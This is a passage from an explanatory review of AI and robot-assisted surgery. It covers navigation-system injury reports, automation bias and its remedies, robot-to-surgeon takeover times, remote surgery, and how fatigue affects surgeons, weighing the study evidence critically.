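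In surgery, the most prominent reports concern TruDi, Acclarent's navigation system that gives ear, nose and throat surgeons imaging and live feedback. Blaze Media's opinion column *Would you want AI making decisions for your doctor* (2026) relays the findings of a 2026 Reuters investigation of the system. TruDi had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent added machine learning in 2021. Before that, the FDA had received seven complaints of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since then, it has received 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and eight of serious injuries.

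The reports and lawsuits allege that TruDi misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were inside patients' heads. The reported injuries include a leak of the fluid around the brain, a puncture of the base of the skull, and two strokes after damage to a major artery. One lawsuit, in Dallas, alleges that the system "misled and misdirected" a surgeon who then cut a carotid artery. Another alleges that the product was safer before the AI was added. Nobody has proved that the AI caused any of these injuries.

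The rise in reports doesn't prove it either. The figures don't show how many operations used TruDi before and after the change, so the number of injuries per operation is unknown. The second period is also longer than the first. A report to the FDA records a suspicion, and people may report more problems once they know a device contains AI. An investigator would have to compare the position on the screen with the instrument's true position at the moment of injury, then establish whether the older software would have made the same error.

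Even if the display was wrong, that would not show automation bias. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, treats automation bias as a risk in how people interpret a system's output, not a flaw in its code or data. Surgeons use navigation partly because they can't see an artery behind bone. If nothing in view contradicted the display, the surgeon's trust was reasonable and the fault lay in the product. If the anatomy on the endoscope image clearly didn't match the display, over-reliance could be part of the explanation. The distinction also matters for liability.

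Blaze Media also cites research from Yale and Johns Hopkins that linked 60 AI medical devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorization. The recall rate was about twice that of all devices authorized under similar rules. These findings are a reason to expect faults in new AI products, but a recall doesn't show that anyone was injured or that a user overlooked an error.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

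*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation* concludes that various measures can reduce automation bias but none can reliably remove it. Most measures researchers propose for clinical AI are supported more by reasoning than by evidence.

Surgeons could commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. In Sánchez's description of well-calibrated reliance, the clinician forms a view first, then treats the AI's output as one piece of evidence and checks any disagreement. He presents this as a concept rather than a tested method. Aubreville's pathologists had made independent estimates and still abandoned some correct ones for wrong advice, so judging first does not guarantee that surgeons will reject the AI's errors, but it does make disagreement visible. A surgeon could mark the intended cut before the overlay appears, which would be practical before clipping a duct but too slow for every movement.

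Software can also show how uncertain its output is, for instance by fading an overlay where the edge of an organ is unclear. *Automated Contouring and Planning* lists this as a possible way to prevent automation bias, along with training users on when a system is reliable. But a probability with two decimal places may look more certain than the data justify, as *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* points out. The stated confidence also has to match the error rate. If software labels 100 suggestions "90% certain" and 25 of them are wrong, the label encourages surgeons to trust suggestions they should check.

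Abstaining goes further, because the software withholds advice that is likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues estimated that this could reduce automation bias by 41.7% in their knee-ligament cases, from about 1.6 to 1.0 errors per 100 cases. This is the most specific figure for any of the remedies, but it did not come from a trial in which clinicians used the modified system. O'Keeffe describes a gallbladder system that did abstain during surgery, withholding confirmation in every case where inflammation or distorted anatomy had prevented the surgeon from obtaining the critical view.

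A system that abstains by showing nothing could cause errors of omission, because the surgeon may take a blank screen to mean there is no danger. It should display a clear message that it can't assess the anatomy.

Having the AI explain its answers is a popular idea, but the evidence for it is discouraging. Leivaditis and colleagues describe a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 complex cardiac cases. The surgeons then saw experts' reference answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of ratings from favorable to unfavorable and only 2.59% the other way. Leon and colleagues concluded that the main problem was surgeons accepting plausible but incorrect reasoning. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Explanations that surgeons can check by eye, such as an outline of the structure the software has identified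 as the duct, seem more promising.

Planted errors measure automation bias rather than prevent it. STITCHES recommends testing AI guidance for this bias before clinical use, and the gallbladder experiment shows how. Planting a wrong overlay in a real operation would be unethical, but a manufacturer could plant one in a simulator or in recorded video, including recordings of inflamed gallbladders. The test would need a comparison without AI, to separate the errors that the overlay causes from those that surgeons would make anyway. Some planted errors should be missing markings, because a surgeon who checks every green zone may still overlook an artery that the software failed to mark.

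## What happens when control passes between robot and surgeon?

A surgeon who notices a robot going wrong still has to regain control before it does harm. A handover is any transfer of control, whether from robot to surgeon, from surgeon to robot or from one person to another. The takeover time runs from the failure, or the robot's request for help, until the human is controlling the system.

Suppose an instrument is moving at 5 mm/s and the surgeon needs 2 seconds to take over. If the robot carries on in the meantime, the instrument travels 10 mm, several times the thickness of the bowel wall:

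distance traveled = speed × takeover time

During those 2 seconds, the surgeon or the software has to detect the problem, an alert may have to reach the surgeon, and the surgeon has to work out what is happening and take the controls. After that, the surgeon still has to regain steady performance.

Either the robot or the surgeon can start a handover. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, a robot that can't handle a situation should request a handover as soon as possible and then yield control safely. If the surgeon starts the handover, the robot should yield as quickly as possible. The paper adds that studies of surgical automation rarely test either ability.

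### Detecting the problem

One of the few tests on tissue comes from Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*. A da Vinci research robot had to pull pieces of chicken and beef into a target shape. Five neural networks each proposed a movement, and the robot carried out the average. The networks were trained on the same simulated examples but from different random starting points.

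The researchers measured how much the neural networks disagreed about the instrument's position and about its rotation. Disagreement may mean that the tissue is unlike anything in the networks' training. The amount of disagreement predicted failure poorly, but its change at the first step predicted failure well, because disagreement fell more sharply in successful attempts. If it did not fall far enough, the robot requested help and a person finished the task by teleoperation.

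| Signal | Failures caught | Failures missed | Needless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 19 of 21 | 2 | 4 of 19 |
| Rotation | 19 of 21 | 2 | 8 of 19 |
| Both together | 20 of 21 | 1 | 9 of 19 |

On its own, the robot would have failed in 21 of the 40 trials. With the position signal and a human helper, only two trials failed. But a robot fit for patients would fail far less often, and most of its requests for help would then be needless. If it failed in 5 of 100 tasks and the signal's error rates stayed the same, the position signal would produce four or five justified requests and about 20 needless ones. A surgeon might soon stop taking the requests seriously. In another test, with two arms, the position signal triggered seven requests in ten trials, and only one was necessary.

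The experiment tested whether the robot requested help at the right time, not how quickly a person could respond. It also used dead tissue, so nothing got worse while the robot waited.

### Alerting the surgeon

A tone can attract attention without indicating what is wrong. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues, 2024) reports an online study about drones that tested more informative alerts. Participants chose the right response more often when a voice gave the reason for the request and the display highlighted the relevant readings. Shortening the spoken message from a full sentence (3.2 seconds) to a few words (2.1 seconds) did not make responses faster or more accurate.

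The drone operators had up to 17 seconds in total. In surgery, an instrument moving at 5 mm/s would travel 16 mm during a 3.2-second sentence, so the robot should slow down or stop before it explains. Explaining can also delay the takeover, as in a driving experiment that Gundappa and colleagues review, where people took longer to grab the steering wheel when an explanation came with the request. In another, a tone 20 seconds before the request made drivers brake sooner. A robot about to finish its part of a planned task could easily give that much notice, but it can't do so for a sudden bleed.

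### Working out what is happening

Before taking over from the robot, a surgeon needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, a surgeon who sees blood also needs to realize that a clip has slipped off an artery and expect the artery to disappear behind other tissue within seconds.

The console gives surgeons a magnified view of the tissue, but those who immerse themselves in it can lose track of the patient, the team and the robot's arms, which may then collide, according to *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*. Surgeons typically sit 2 to 5 meters from the patient, according to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, and may be slow to learn that the patient's condition is deteriorating. Colleagues can compensate by speaking up, a strategy that *Team members' reflections in debriefings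 after simulated robot-assisted surgery* also describes. But the bedside staff have less to do when the surgeon controls more of the instruments, so their attention may drift too.

### Driving a car from a surgical console

Researchers at Óbuda University in Budapest have measured takeovers on a da Vinci console, but during simulated driving rather than surgery. They fixed parts of a 3D-printed steering wheel to the hand controls, adapted the pedals and showed the simulator in the viewer. The console suited the purpose because people can see the road only when their head is in the viewer.

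In *Situation Awareness at Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Nagy, Drexler and colleagues tested seven people in 2020, each in eight scenarios. The car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds while the participant typed a text message with their head outside the viewer. Then an alarm sounded and the car immediately switched to manual control. In half of the scenarios, a pedestrian stepped into the road 3 seconds ahead of the car. In the others, the alarm was false and the pedestrian stayed on the sidewalk. The researchers also varied the oncoming traffic and the weather.

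Nagy and colleagues measured takeover time from the alarm to the first large movement of the wheel or brake. Participants' averages ranged from roughly 1.6 to 3.2 seconds, and the typical time fell slightly over the eight scenarios, though the paper reports no significance tests. They suggest that their results apply to real driving because they match published takeover times, but the published range they cite, 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, is so wide that the match is weak evidence.

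In the later, larger study, *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (*Sensors*, 2025), Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues tested 15 licensed drivers in four clear-weather scenarios. After each one, participants answered questions about the scene, gaining a point for each right answer and losing one for each wrong answer.

| Average | Runs without a collision | Runs with a collision | Significant difference or correlation? |
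|---|---|---|---|
| Situation-awareness score | 3.87 | 2.79 | no (p = 0.078) |
| Takeover time | 2.70 s | 2.82 s | no |
| Satisfaction with own reaction | 3.35 | 1.93 | yes |

Most collisions were with the curb. Awareness scores rose by 0.27 points per scenario and there were fewer collisions in the last two scenarios, but takeover times did not improve. Levendovics and colleagues conclude that understanding the situation matters more than reacting quickly. This is plausible, but their data support it only weakly. Higher awareness was significantly associated with fewer collisions only in the third and fourth scenarios. Everyone went through the scenarios in the same order, so the effects of practice can't be separated from those of the scenarios. Participants answered the awareness questions after the event, when a crash might have disturbed their memory of the scene, and some questions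 concerned details such as the color of the pedestrian's pants. Reaction speed may also have seemed unimportant because the average takeover took about 2.7 of the 3 seconds between the alarm and the pedestrian, leaving hardly any time to steer or brake.

The participants' driving experience was not related to their awareness, takeover time or collisions. The study tested none of them as surgeons, and it had no comparison group that kept watching the road, as a surgeon supervising a robot is supposed to do.

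### What makes a takeover slow?

The most comprehensive evidence on takeover time comes from cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles published from 2010 to 2025. It counts the takeover as complete at the driver's first deliberate input, usually when the wheel has turned by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by more than 10%.

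Liang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases, in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds and study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues identify 23 factors that affect the time, including fatigue, workload, other activities and the form of the alert. In one experiment, undistracted young drivers needed 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. In another, drivers on the phone responded in 2.56 seconds to a visual alert and in 2.15 seconds to a visual alert with a vibration.

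A minority of people also need much longer than average to take over, and a system designed around the average would fail them. This probably applies to surgeons too, as does the finding that complicated situations slow people down.

The times in seconds from these driving experiments don't transfer to surgery. Many of the experiments distracted the driver with a phone or a video, whereas a supervising surgeon should already be looking at the tissue, which could make a surgeon faster. But the automated car could usually calculate how long it had before reaching a known obstacle, and software can't calculate when a weakened vessel will tear. A surgeon's hand controls may also be pointing in a different direction from the instruments, whereas a driver grabs a steering wheel that is already connected to the car.

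### Why the hands and instruments have to match

While a robot works by itself, the instrument moves but the surgeon's hand control usually stays where it was. If the instrument copied the control's exact position and angle when the two reconnected, it would jump.

Software can prevent a jump in position by counting only the movement that follows the takeover:

instrument position = position at takeover + scaling × hand movement since takeover

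When the surgeon takes over, the instrument stays still because the surgeon's hand has not yet moved. Angles are harder to handle, because surgeons expect the jaws to point the way their hand points. If 10 mm jaws snapped to the angle of a hand control turned 40 degrees away from them, the tip would sweep about 7 mm through whatever was next to it.

This is why the da Vinci makes surgeons match their grip to the instrument's. Icons showing how to do this appear whenever staff insert a new instrument, according to Henry Ford Health's *dry lab appendix*. A research platform called *ARTS* (2026) reconnects an instrument only when the handle is within 10 degrees of the instrument's angle. With 10 mm jaws, that would limit a jump to less than 2 mm. The glove controller described in *Sensory Glove-Based Surgical Robot User Interface* (2024) instead realigns its coordinates with the instrument each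 time the surgeon reconnects. This saves the surgeon from turning their hand to match, though the hand and the jaws may then point in visibly different directions.

Reconnecting a hand control can be very smooth. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) reports a test in a live pig in which the surgeon disconnected the right hand control, moved it and reconnected it 46 times. During disconnection, the hand typically moved 56.5 mm and the instrument 0.10 mm, and the commanded position typically jumped by only 11 micrometers on reconnection. But in four cases the instrument moved between 2.6 and 17.8 mm while it was disconnected, and the software accepted the new position as the starting point. The surgeon therefore has to look where the instrument is before moving it, even if reconnection causes no jump.

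All this adds to the takeover time, especially if the surgeon has looked up from the console and first has to put their head back in the viewer. A robot could shorten the process by using motors to keep the idle hand controls always aligned with the instruments.

### Regaining a steady performance

The first deliberate movement doesn't mean that the human is performing well again. Liang and colleagues therefore divide the warning time that a car should give into two parts:

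time budget = takeover time + buffer

In the driving studies compared, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to take over, and the recommended time budgets left them a further 6 seconds. A surgeon may similarly need several seconds to judge the depth of the picture and the tension on the tissue. If surgeons took over in 2.7 seconds on average, a robot that stopped 3 seconds before a critical step would leave them almost no buffer. However, drivers may mistake very early takeover requests for false alarms.

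Planned handovers avoid most of this pressure. In 2020, Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested them with six people on a peg-moving task in a surgical simulator (*Supervised Semi-Autonomous Control for Surgical Robot Based on Bayesian Optimization*). The person gripped, passed and placed the peg. The robot carried it between positions, starting from a standstill and slowing to a stop before it returned control.

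During the robot's part, the person could still add a correction to its movement by pushing the hand control away from its resting point. The further they pushed, the more strongly the control pushed back, which let them feel how large the correction was. Compared with full manual control, the distance their hands traveled fell from 4.72 to 2.37 meters, and they used the clutch 8.0 times instead of 15.9. The task took about as long either way (107 and 111 seconds). The results suggest that frequent planned handovers need not slow people down, but nothing went wrong in the simulation that would have required a sudden takeover.

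### Slow down, stop, hold or withdraw?

What the robot does while it waits for the surgeon can matter more than the surgeon's speed. In the opening example, an instrument that drops to 1 mm/s as soon as the problem occurs travels 2 mm instead of 10 mm during the 2-second takeover. If it stops at once, it travels hardly at all. Each response has its own dangers:

| Response | Where it makes sense | Where it is dangerous |
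|---|---|---|
| Slow down | the software is unsure and nothing fragile is close | the instrument is already touching a vessel |
| Stop | the instrument is free and the tissue is still | a vessel is bleeding, or a blade or needle is in moving tissue |
| Hold tissue | the jaws are closing off a vessel or keeping an organ out of the way | the grip or pull is itself causing damage |
| Withdraw | the jaws are empty and the way out is clear | the jaws or a needle are still attached to tissue |

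Suppose a robot cuts a clipped artery, the clip slips off, and the artery bleeds at 100 milliliters per minute. The software detects something unusual and stops the instruments, but the artery keeps bleeding. A surgeon who takes over in 3 seconds can grip the artery after the patient has lost 5 milliliters of blood. If the surgeon needs 30 seconds, the patient loses 50 milliliters, which may hide the artery from the camera.

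A much longer interruption happened in the live-pig test of the new console, when a fault on the patient's side of the system froze both instruments for 3.7 minutes. At the assumed bleeding rate, a patient would lose 370 milliliters of blood in that time. However, if an instrument's jaws were closed around the artery when it froze, stopping would be the right response, because it would keep the artery shut.

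A single emergency response for every situation is therefore a poor design. The software should respond to what each instrument is doing. It should keep closed jaws closed and switch off the current to a cautery tool, which would otherwise keep burning the tissue where it stopped. It also helps if the surgeon always controls at least one arm. In the two-arm test by Thompson and colleagues, a person teleoperated one arm throughout. A surgeon in that position could press on a bleeding vessel without waiting for the other arm.

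### When the surgeon is in another city

In remote surgery, the surgeon may be thousands of kilometers away. If the connection fails, they cannot take over, so someone beside the patient has to.

Jacques Marescaux and colleagues demonstrated remote surgery in 2001, when surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. They reported an average delay of 155 milliseconds in *Transatlantic robot-assisted telesurgery*. An instrument moving at 5 mm/s travels about 0.8 mm in that time. In June 2024, the urologist Zhang Xu operated from Rome on the prostate of a patient in Beijing, where a second surgical team stood by. A year later, Vipul Patel in Orlando removed the prostate of a patient in Angola. He told ABC News that his team at the patient's side would take over and finish the operation if the connection failed.

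A remote operation tests the handover to the backup surgeon only if the connection fails. The backup surgeon needs to follow the operation closely enough to take over at any moment, just as a surgeon supervising an autonomous robot does. The robot also has to detect the loss of signal by itself and respond safely, since the remote surgeon can no longer send a command to stop.

How fast the local team can act depends on what has failed. If only the connection is lost, a surgeon at a second console in the same room could match grips and continue. If the robot has failed, staff have to remove the instruments and detach the arms before anyone can operate by hand. Such emergency removals also happen in ordinary robotic surgery. *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team* reports interviews with staff at a Brazilian hospital, seven of whom had experienced one. Four of the seven blamed power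 failures, overheating or an unresponsive system. One nurse described detaching the robot after a power failure. The system restarted, but the surgeon no longer trusted it to remain stable and switched to open surgery.

During the 3.7-minute stall in the live-pig test, the console continued to send commands normally while the instruments stood still. A remote surgeon would need a display of the robot's actual state, not just of the connection, to know that the local team had to step in. *Medicolegal aspects* recommends that teams discuss the plan for an emergency conversion before every robotic operation. For remote surgery, that plan should also name the person who decides that the connection has failed.

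### Does it harm patients when one person takes over from another?

Hospitals have much more experience with handovers between people. Anesthesiologists regularly replace each other during long operations, and two large studies of this practice reached opposite results.

*Association Between Handover of Anesthesia Care and Adverse Postoperative Outcomes Among Patients Undergoing Major Surgery* (Jones, Cherry and colleagues, 2018) analyzed the records of 313,066 adults in Ontario. In 5,941 cases (1.9%), one anesthesiologist handed over completely to another. Within 30 days, 44% of these patients had died, returned to the hospital or had a major complication, compared with 29% of the other patients. After adjustment for known differences between the groups, the gap was 6.8 percentage points (confidence interval 4.5 to 9.1).

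Meersch, Weiss and colleagues (2022) then ran a randomized trial, *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality, Readmission, or Postoperative Complications Among Adults*. They assigned 1,817 seriously ill patients at 12 German centers to either a complete handover or none. A similar combined outcome occurred in 30% of patients with a handover and 33% of those without. The difference of −2.5 percentage points (confidence interval −6.8 to 1.9) was not statistically significant.

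The trial's results are incompatible with an increase of more than about 2 points, while the low end of the Ontario estimate is 4.5, so the trial's size alone does not explain why it found no harm. The most likely explanation is that handovers in Ontario were more common in operations that were already going badly. Complications make an operation longer and more likely to run past the end of a shift, so they may have caused the handover rather than resulted from it. Randomization removes such a difference by design, while statistical adjustment can remove it only if the records describe it well.

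The handovers may also have differed. The trial included only scheduled operations, while more than a quarter of those in Ontario were not elective. A handover during an emergency could be harmful even if a planned one is safe. The German centers had no standardized handover procedure, so special checklists don't explain the good result.

The trial therefore supports planned handovers between trained people, in which the person leaving can describe the patient's condition and answer questions. A robot that stops at a planned point and displays what it has done could come close to those conditions. A surgeon who must take over suddenly when the robot fails gets no such briefing, and neither study of anesthesiologists tested that situation.

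## How does fatigue affect surgeons who operate by robot?

A surgeon who supervises a robot, or has to take over from it, may be tired from hours of work or a bad night's sleep. On simulators, surgeons handle robotic instruments worse when they are tired. The evidence from patients is mixed, partly because studies of real operations measure fatigue and its effects more crudely than simulator studies do.

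### Four kinds of strain

A surgeon who feels tired may be short of sleep, worn out by long concentration or sore from holding one posture. Cognitive workload is the share of mental capacity that a task takes up, and it is distinct from all three.

| Strain | What it is | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep loss | too little sleep, or poor sleep, before the operation | hours slept, ratings of sleep quality, wearable devices |
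| Mental fatigue | attention and judgment decline after long work | questionnaires, changes in performance over time |
| Muscular fatigue | a muscle becomes less able to maintain its force | electrical activity of the muscle, ratings of discomfort |
| High cognitive workload | the task leaves little mental capacity for anything else | questionnaires, heart rhythm, brain activity, pupil size |

Even a well-rested surgeon has a high workload while stopping a bleed, but that workload falls once the bleeding stops. Mental fatigue, however, builds up over hours and remains when the task becomes easier. Agarwal, Ang and Wong (2026) point out in *Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery* that a very low workload can also lead to errors, because attention drifts. This could affect a surgeon who only watches a robot.

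Researchers measure muscle fatigue with electromyography, which records a muscle's electrical activity through electrodes stuck to the skin. Shugaba, Lambert and colleagues (2022) explain in *Should All Minimal Access Surgery Be Robot-Assisted?* that the nervous system compensates for a tiring muscle by activating more nerve cells or making them fire faster. The signal therefore changes even if the surgeon keeps applying the same force. But a stronger signal doesn't prove fatigue by itself, because the muscle may just be working harder.

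The most common workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. The ratings combine into a score from 0 to 100.

The Surgery Task Load Index (SURG-TLX) is a version for surgeons. It keeps the three kinds of demand but replaces the other scales with task complexity, situational stress and distractions. Moore, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Surgeons' display reduced mental effort and workload while performing robotically assisted surgical*, tasks, describe how it works. The surgeon compares the six dimensions in pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. There are 15 pairs, and a dimension's weight is the number of times the surgeon picks it, from 0 to 5. The surgeon then rates each dimension on a 20-point scale:

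total workload = sum of (weight × rating)

Suppose a surgeon gives mental demand a weight of 5 and a rating of 12, which makes 5 × 12 = 60 points. Task complexity adds 4 × 10 = 40, stress 3 × 8 = 24, time pressure 2 × 6 = 12 and physical demand 1 × 10 = 10. Distractions have a weight of 0, so they add nothing, even if the surgeon rates them 15 out of 20. The total is 146. The weights always add up to 15, so the highest possible total is 15 × 20 = 300, although Moore and colleagues give the possible range as 0 to 600.

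Both questionnaires depend on memory and reduce a whole operation to one number, although the workload may have peaked for only ten minutes. Heart rhythm can show changes as they happen, since the intervals between beats vary less under stress, but caffeine, exercise and even talking also affect it. Questionnaires and heart measurements can also disagree. In *Cognitive ergonomics and robotic surgery* (2024), Wong and Crowe describe a study in which NASA-TLX scores were the same for robotic and conventional keyhole surgery, while heart measurements suggested less fatigue with the robot.

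### After a night on call

Twenty trainee surgeons in Timișoara, Romania, took a robotic simulator test before and after an 18-hour overnight shift, during which they slept 2.75 hours on average. Cumpanas, Ferician and colleagues (2020), in *Does sleep deprivation alter virtual reality-based robotic surgical skills?*, tested the same people again about a week later, before and after a normal night. The average scores were:

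| Exercise | Before and after the night shift | Before and after a normal night |
|---|---|---|
| Placing rings on pegs | 82, then 79 | 81, then 82 |
| Sealing and cutting small vessels | 71, then 66 | 72, then 70 |
| Stitching a sponge | 63, then 52 | 62, then 61 |

After the night shift, trainees' scores fell by about 4% on the easiest exercise and 17% on the hardest. On the hardest exercise, the distance the instruments traveled rose from 355 cm to 528 cm, and the number of collisions rose from 2.4 to 8.4. Trainees who had slept less than three hours lost 15 points on that exercise, compared with 9 points for those who had slept longer.

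Cumpanas and colleagues report all three drops as significant, which is puzzling. Individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations above 20 points on most tests, and the statistical test they used treats the scores before and after the shift as if they came from different people. By that test, a 3-point drop among 20 people would not normally be significant. The pattern is more convincing than the significance levels, because the drops grew with the difficulty of the exercise and the amount of sleep lost. The trainees had also worked through the night, so the experiment can't separate the effects of sleep loss from those of the work. None of them had operated on a patient from a robot's console.

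Research on laparoscopic surgery (keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments) has found larger losses. *A well-rested scalpel* (Le, Dadam and colleagues, 2025) puts the drop in technical performance after sleep loss at 11% to 32%, and cites a 2003 study on a laparoscopic simulator. *Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Surgeons Dexterity* (2019) describes an earlier experiment in which six trainees made 20% more errors and took 14% longer when short of sleep. These percentages come from different tasks and scoring systems, so they don't show that sleep loss affects robotic surgery less.

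*Impact of acute sleep deprivation on laparoscopic performance* (2026) reports that a review by Reijmerink and colleagues found negative effects of fatigue in about half of 24 simulator studies. The results also depend on what researchers count as fatigue. *Impact of Timing During Simulated Vitreoretinal Surgery by Trainees* (2025) found that trainee eye surgeons performed equally well at different times of day and concluded that fatigue did not affect them, but time of day is a poor measure of how tired someone is.

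Wong and Crowe cite research in which fatigue impaired cognitive performance more than skilled movement. A surgeon short of sleep might still place a neat stitch but be slower to realize that the operation needs a new plan. Most simulator exercises test manual skill, so a peg exercise, for example, would not reveal this delay.

### Four hours at the simulator

The Timișoara group also studied surgeons who worked for hours but had not missed a night's sleep. For *The impact of tiredness on virtual reality robotic surgical skills* (2020), Cumpanas, Bardan and colleagues asked 15 surgeons to practice on a simulator for four hours, with a five-minute break every hour. All had experience of open and laparoscopic surgery, but their only robotic training was on simulators. Every hour, they repeated the three exercises from the sleep study.

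Between the start and the end, average scores fell from 84 to 77 on the pegs, from 75 to 68 on the vessels and from 66 to 56 on the sponge. The hourly results for the sponge show when the decline began:

| Average on the sponge exercise | Start | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 250 | 240 | 231 | 245 | 270 |
| Distance the instruments traveled (cm) | 344 | 325 | 322 | 356 | 370 |
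| Dropped objects | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Instruments out of view | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 1.35 | 1.42 |

In the tables reported by Cumpanas and colleagues, most measures of performance were best at two hours and worsened afterward. At three hours, speed was still slightly better than at the start, though instruments left the field of view much more often. Four hours was the first point at which every measure in the table was worse than at the start. However, Cumpanas and colleagues write in their discussion that performance had deteriorated at two hours, and two reviews, one by Wong and Crowe and one by Agarwal and colleagues, repeat the two-hour figure.

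Practice probably improved performance for the first two hours, until fatigue outweighed it. If so, fatigue may have begun before scores began to fall. However, the study had no group that rested between tests, so boredom could explain part of the decline. It also used the same questionable statistical test as the sleep study. It supports the idea that performance declines in long sessions, but not a rule that surgeons should stop after two hours. Experienced robotic surgeons might last longer when doing familiar work and tire sooner during a difficult operation.

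### Do patients fare worse?

*Outcomes of Daytime Procedures Performed by Attending Surgeons after Night Work* (2015), the best known study of patients, found no harm from surgeons' night work. Govindarajan and colleagues used Ontario records to identify surgeons who had treated patients between midnight and 7 a.m. and then performed one of 12 kinds of planned operation that day. They matched each patient to another who had the same procedure by the same surgeon after a night without such work, so that differences in skill between surgeons would not distort the result.

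*Surgery Previous Night Does Not Impact Attending Surgeon Next Day* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2015) describes a study of almost 39,000 patients and 1,448 fully qualified surgeons. The Hospitalist reported that 22.2% of patients whose surgeon had worked the night before died, returned to the hospital or had a complication within 30 days, compared with 22.4% of the others. Both groups had a death rate of 1.1% and a typical operation length of 2.6 hours.

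An American study, *Assessment of Perioperative Outcomes Among Surgeons Who Operated the Night Before* (2022), found much the same across 498,234 daytime operations at 20 institutions. In about 13,000 of them, the surgeon had operated the night before. After adjustment, the rate of death or major complications was 5.9% with or without night work, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

These figures could still miss a real effect, because surgeons who felt exhausted may have canceled their operations. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* notes that the Ontario researchers could not tell how often this happened. If 100 surgeons worked at night and the ten most exhausted postponed their operations, the study would compare only the other 90 with their rested selves. Nancy Baxter, one of the Ontario researchers, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Late shifts don't hurt doctors'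 surgical outcomes* that qualified surgeons have much more freedom than trainees to arrange their schedules around night work.

The records also measure night work rather than lost sleep. A surgeon who treated one patient at half past midnight could still have slept for six hours. If only a fifth of the surgeons were short of sleep, and that raised their patients' rate of bad outcomes from 22% to 25%, the average for the whole group would rise to 22.6%. A simple calculation puts the study's margin of error at about 0.8 percentage points, so it could have missed that 0.6-point rise.

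Experience may also hide the effect of fatigue. A letter in *Outcomes of Procedures Performed by Attending Surgeons after Night Work* (2015), an exchange about the Ontario study, objected that planned operations do not test the abilities that sleep loss damages most, such as devising a new strategy in a crisis. An experienced surgeon who is short of sleep can perform a routine operation largely from habit, but might do worse if an artery tore unexpectedly. Such events are rare in planned surgery, so they would hardly change the average outcome.

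Finally, death, readmission and complications are coarse measures of a surgeon's performance. They also depend on the patient's health and later care, and they don't reflect a clumsy movement that a colleague corrects or a second attempt at a stitch. Agarwal and colleagues add that surgeons who notice their fatigue often compensate by trying harder. The patient may then do well even though the surgeon had less capacity left for an emergency.

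Other studies did find harm. *Analysis of the Effects of Day-Time vs. Night-Time Surgery on Renal Transplant Patient Outcomes* describes a study by Rothschild and colleagues in which results were worse when surgeons had less than six hours of sleep. That study was from a single institution and much smaller than the Ontario one, but it looked at sleep more directly. In the review by Reijmerink and colleagues, about a third of 110 studies of real-life performance found negative effects, usually on only a few of the outcomes measured.

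The large studies are good evidence that patients of experienced surgeons face little added risk on average, as long as those surgeons can postpone operations. They don't show that an exhausted surgeon operates as well as a rested one. Neither focused on robotic surgery.

### Does the robot protect a tired surgeon?

Operating by robot may make fatigue less of a problem for surgeons. Tremor filtering and motion scaling work the same way however tired the surgeon is, and the surgeon can sit at a console.

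*Can robotic assistance mitigate the negative impact of sleep deprivation* (Frieberg, Engström and colleagues, 2025) compared sewing by hand with sewing by robot. Seventeen physicians in Uppsala, Sweden, joined the ends of artificial blood vessels 2 mm wide. In each of five to ten sessions, they completed one join by hand and one with MUSA-2, a robot for microsurgery. Beforehand, they rated their sleep over the past 24 hours as good, moderate or poor. After each join, they rated its workload from 1 to 20 on the six NASA-TLX dimensions.

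When sewing by hand, participants found the work more mentally and physically demanding after poor sleep than after good or moderate sleep. They also reported more effort and frustration after poor sleep than after moderate sleep. When they used the robot, sleep made no significant difference to any of the six ratings. High stress was associated with greater mental demand with both methods.

This doesn't establish that the robot protects against fatigue. Average workload was higher with the robot than by hand at every level of sleep. None of the participants had used a robot for microsurgery before, and seven had no surgical training at all. Learning the robot may have been so demanding that a poor night's sleep added little to the workload, a possibility Frieberg and colleagues acknowledge. The comparisons they report are also between levels of sleep within each method, and an effect that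 is significant by hand but not with the robot doesn't establish that the two effects differ.

More importantly, the study measured how hard the work felt to people, not how well they did it. One of the six scales is called "performance", but it records how successful people thought they were. Frieberg and colleagues did not report how long the joins took or whether they leaked, and they call for research on these questions. The corresponding author has also been on the medical advisory board of the robot's maker since 2022.

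Surgeons can find an instrument less demanding and still perform worse with it. Shugaba and colleagues describe an experiment in which 117 surgeons at a conference stitched in a simulator. Most scored higher with laparoscopic instruments than with the robot, yet they found the laparoscopic instruments more physically demanding and preferred the robot. A tired surgeon might likewise find a robot comfortable while making more mistakes with it.

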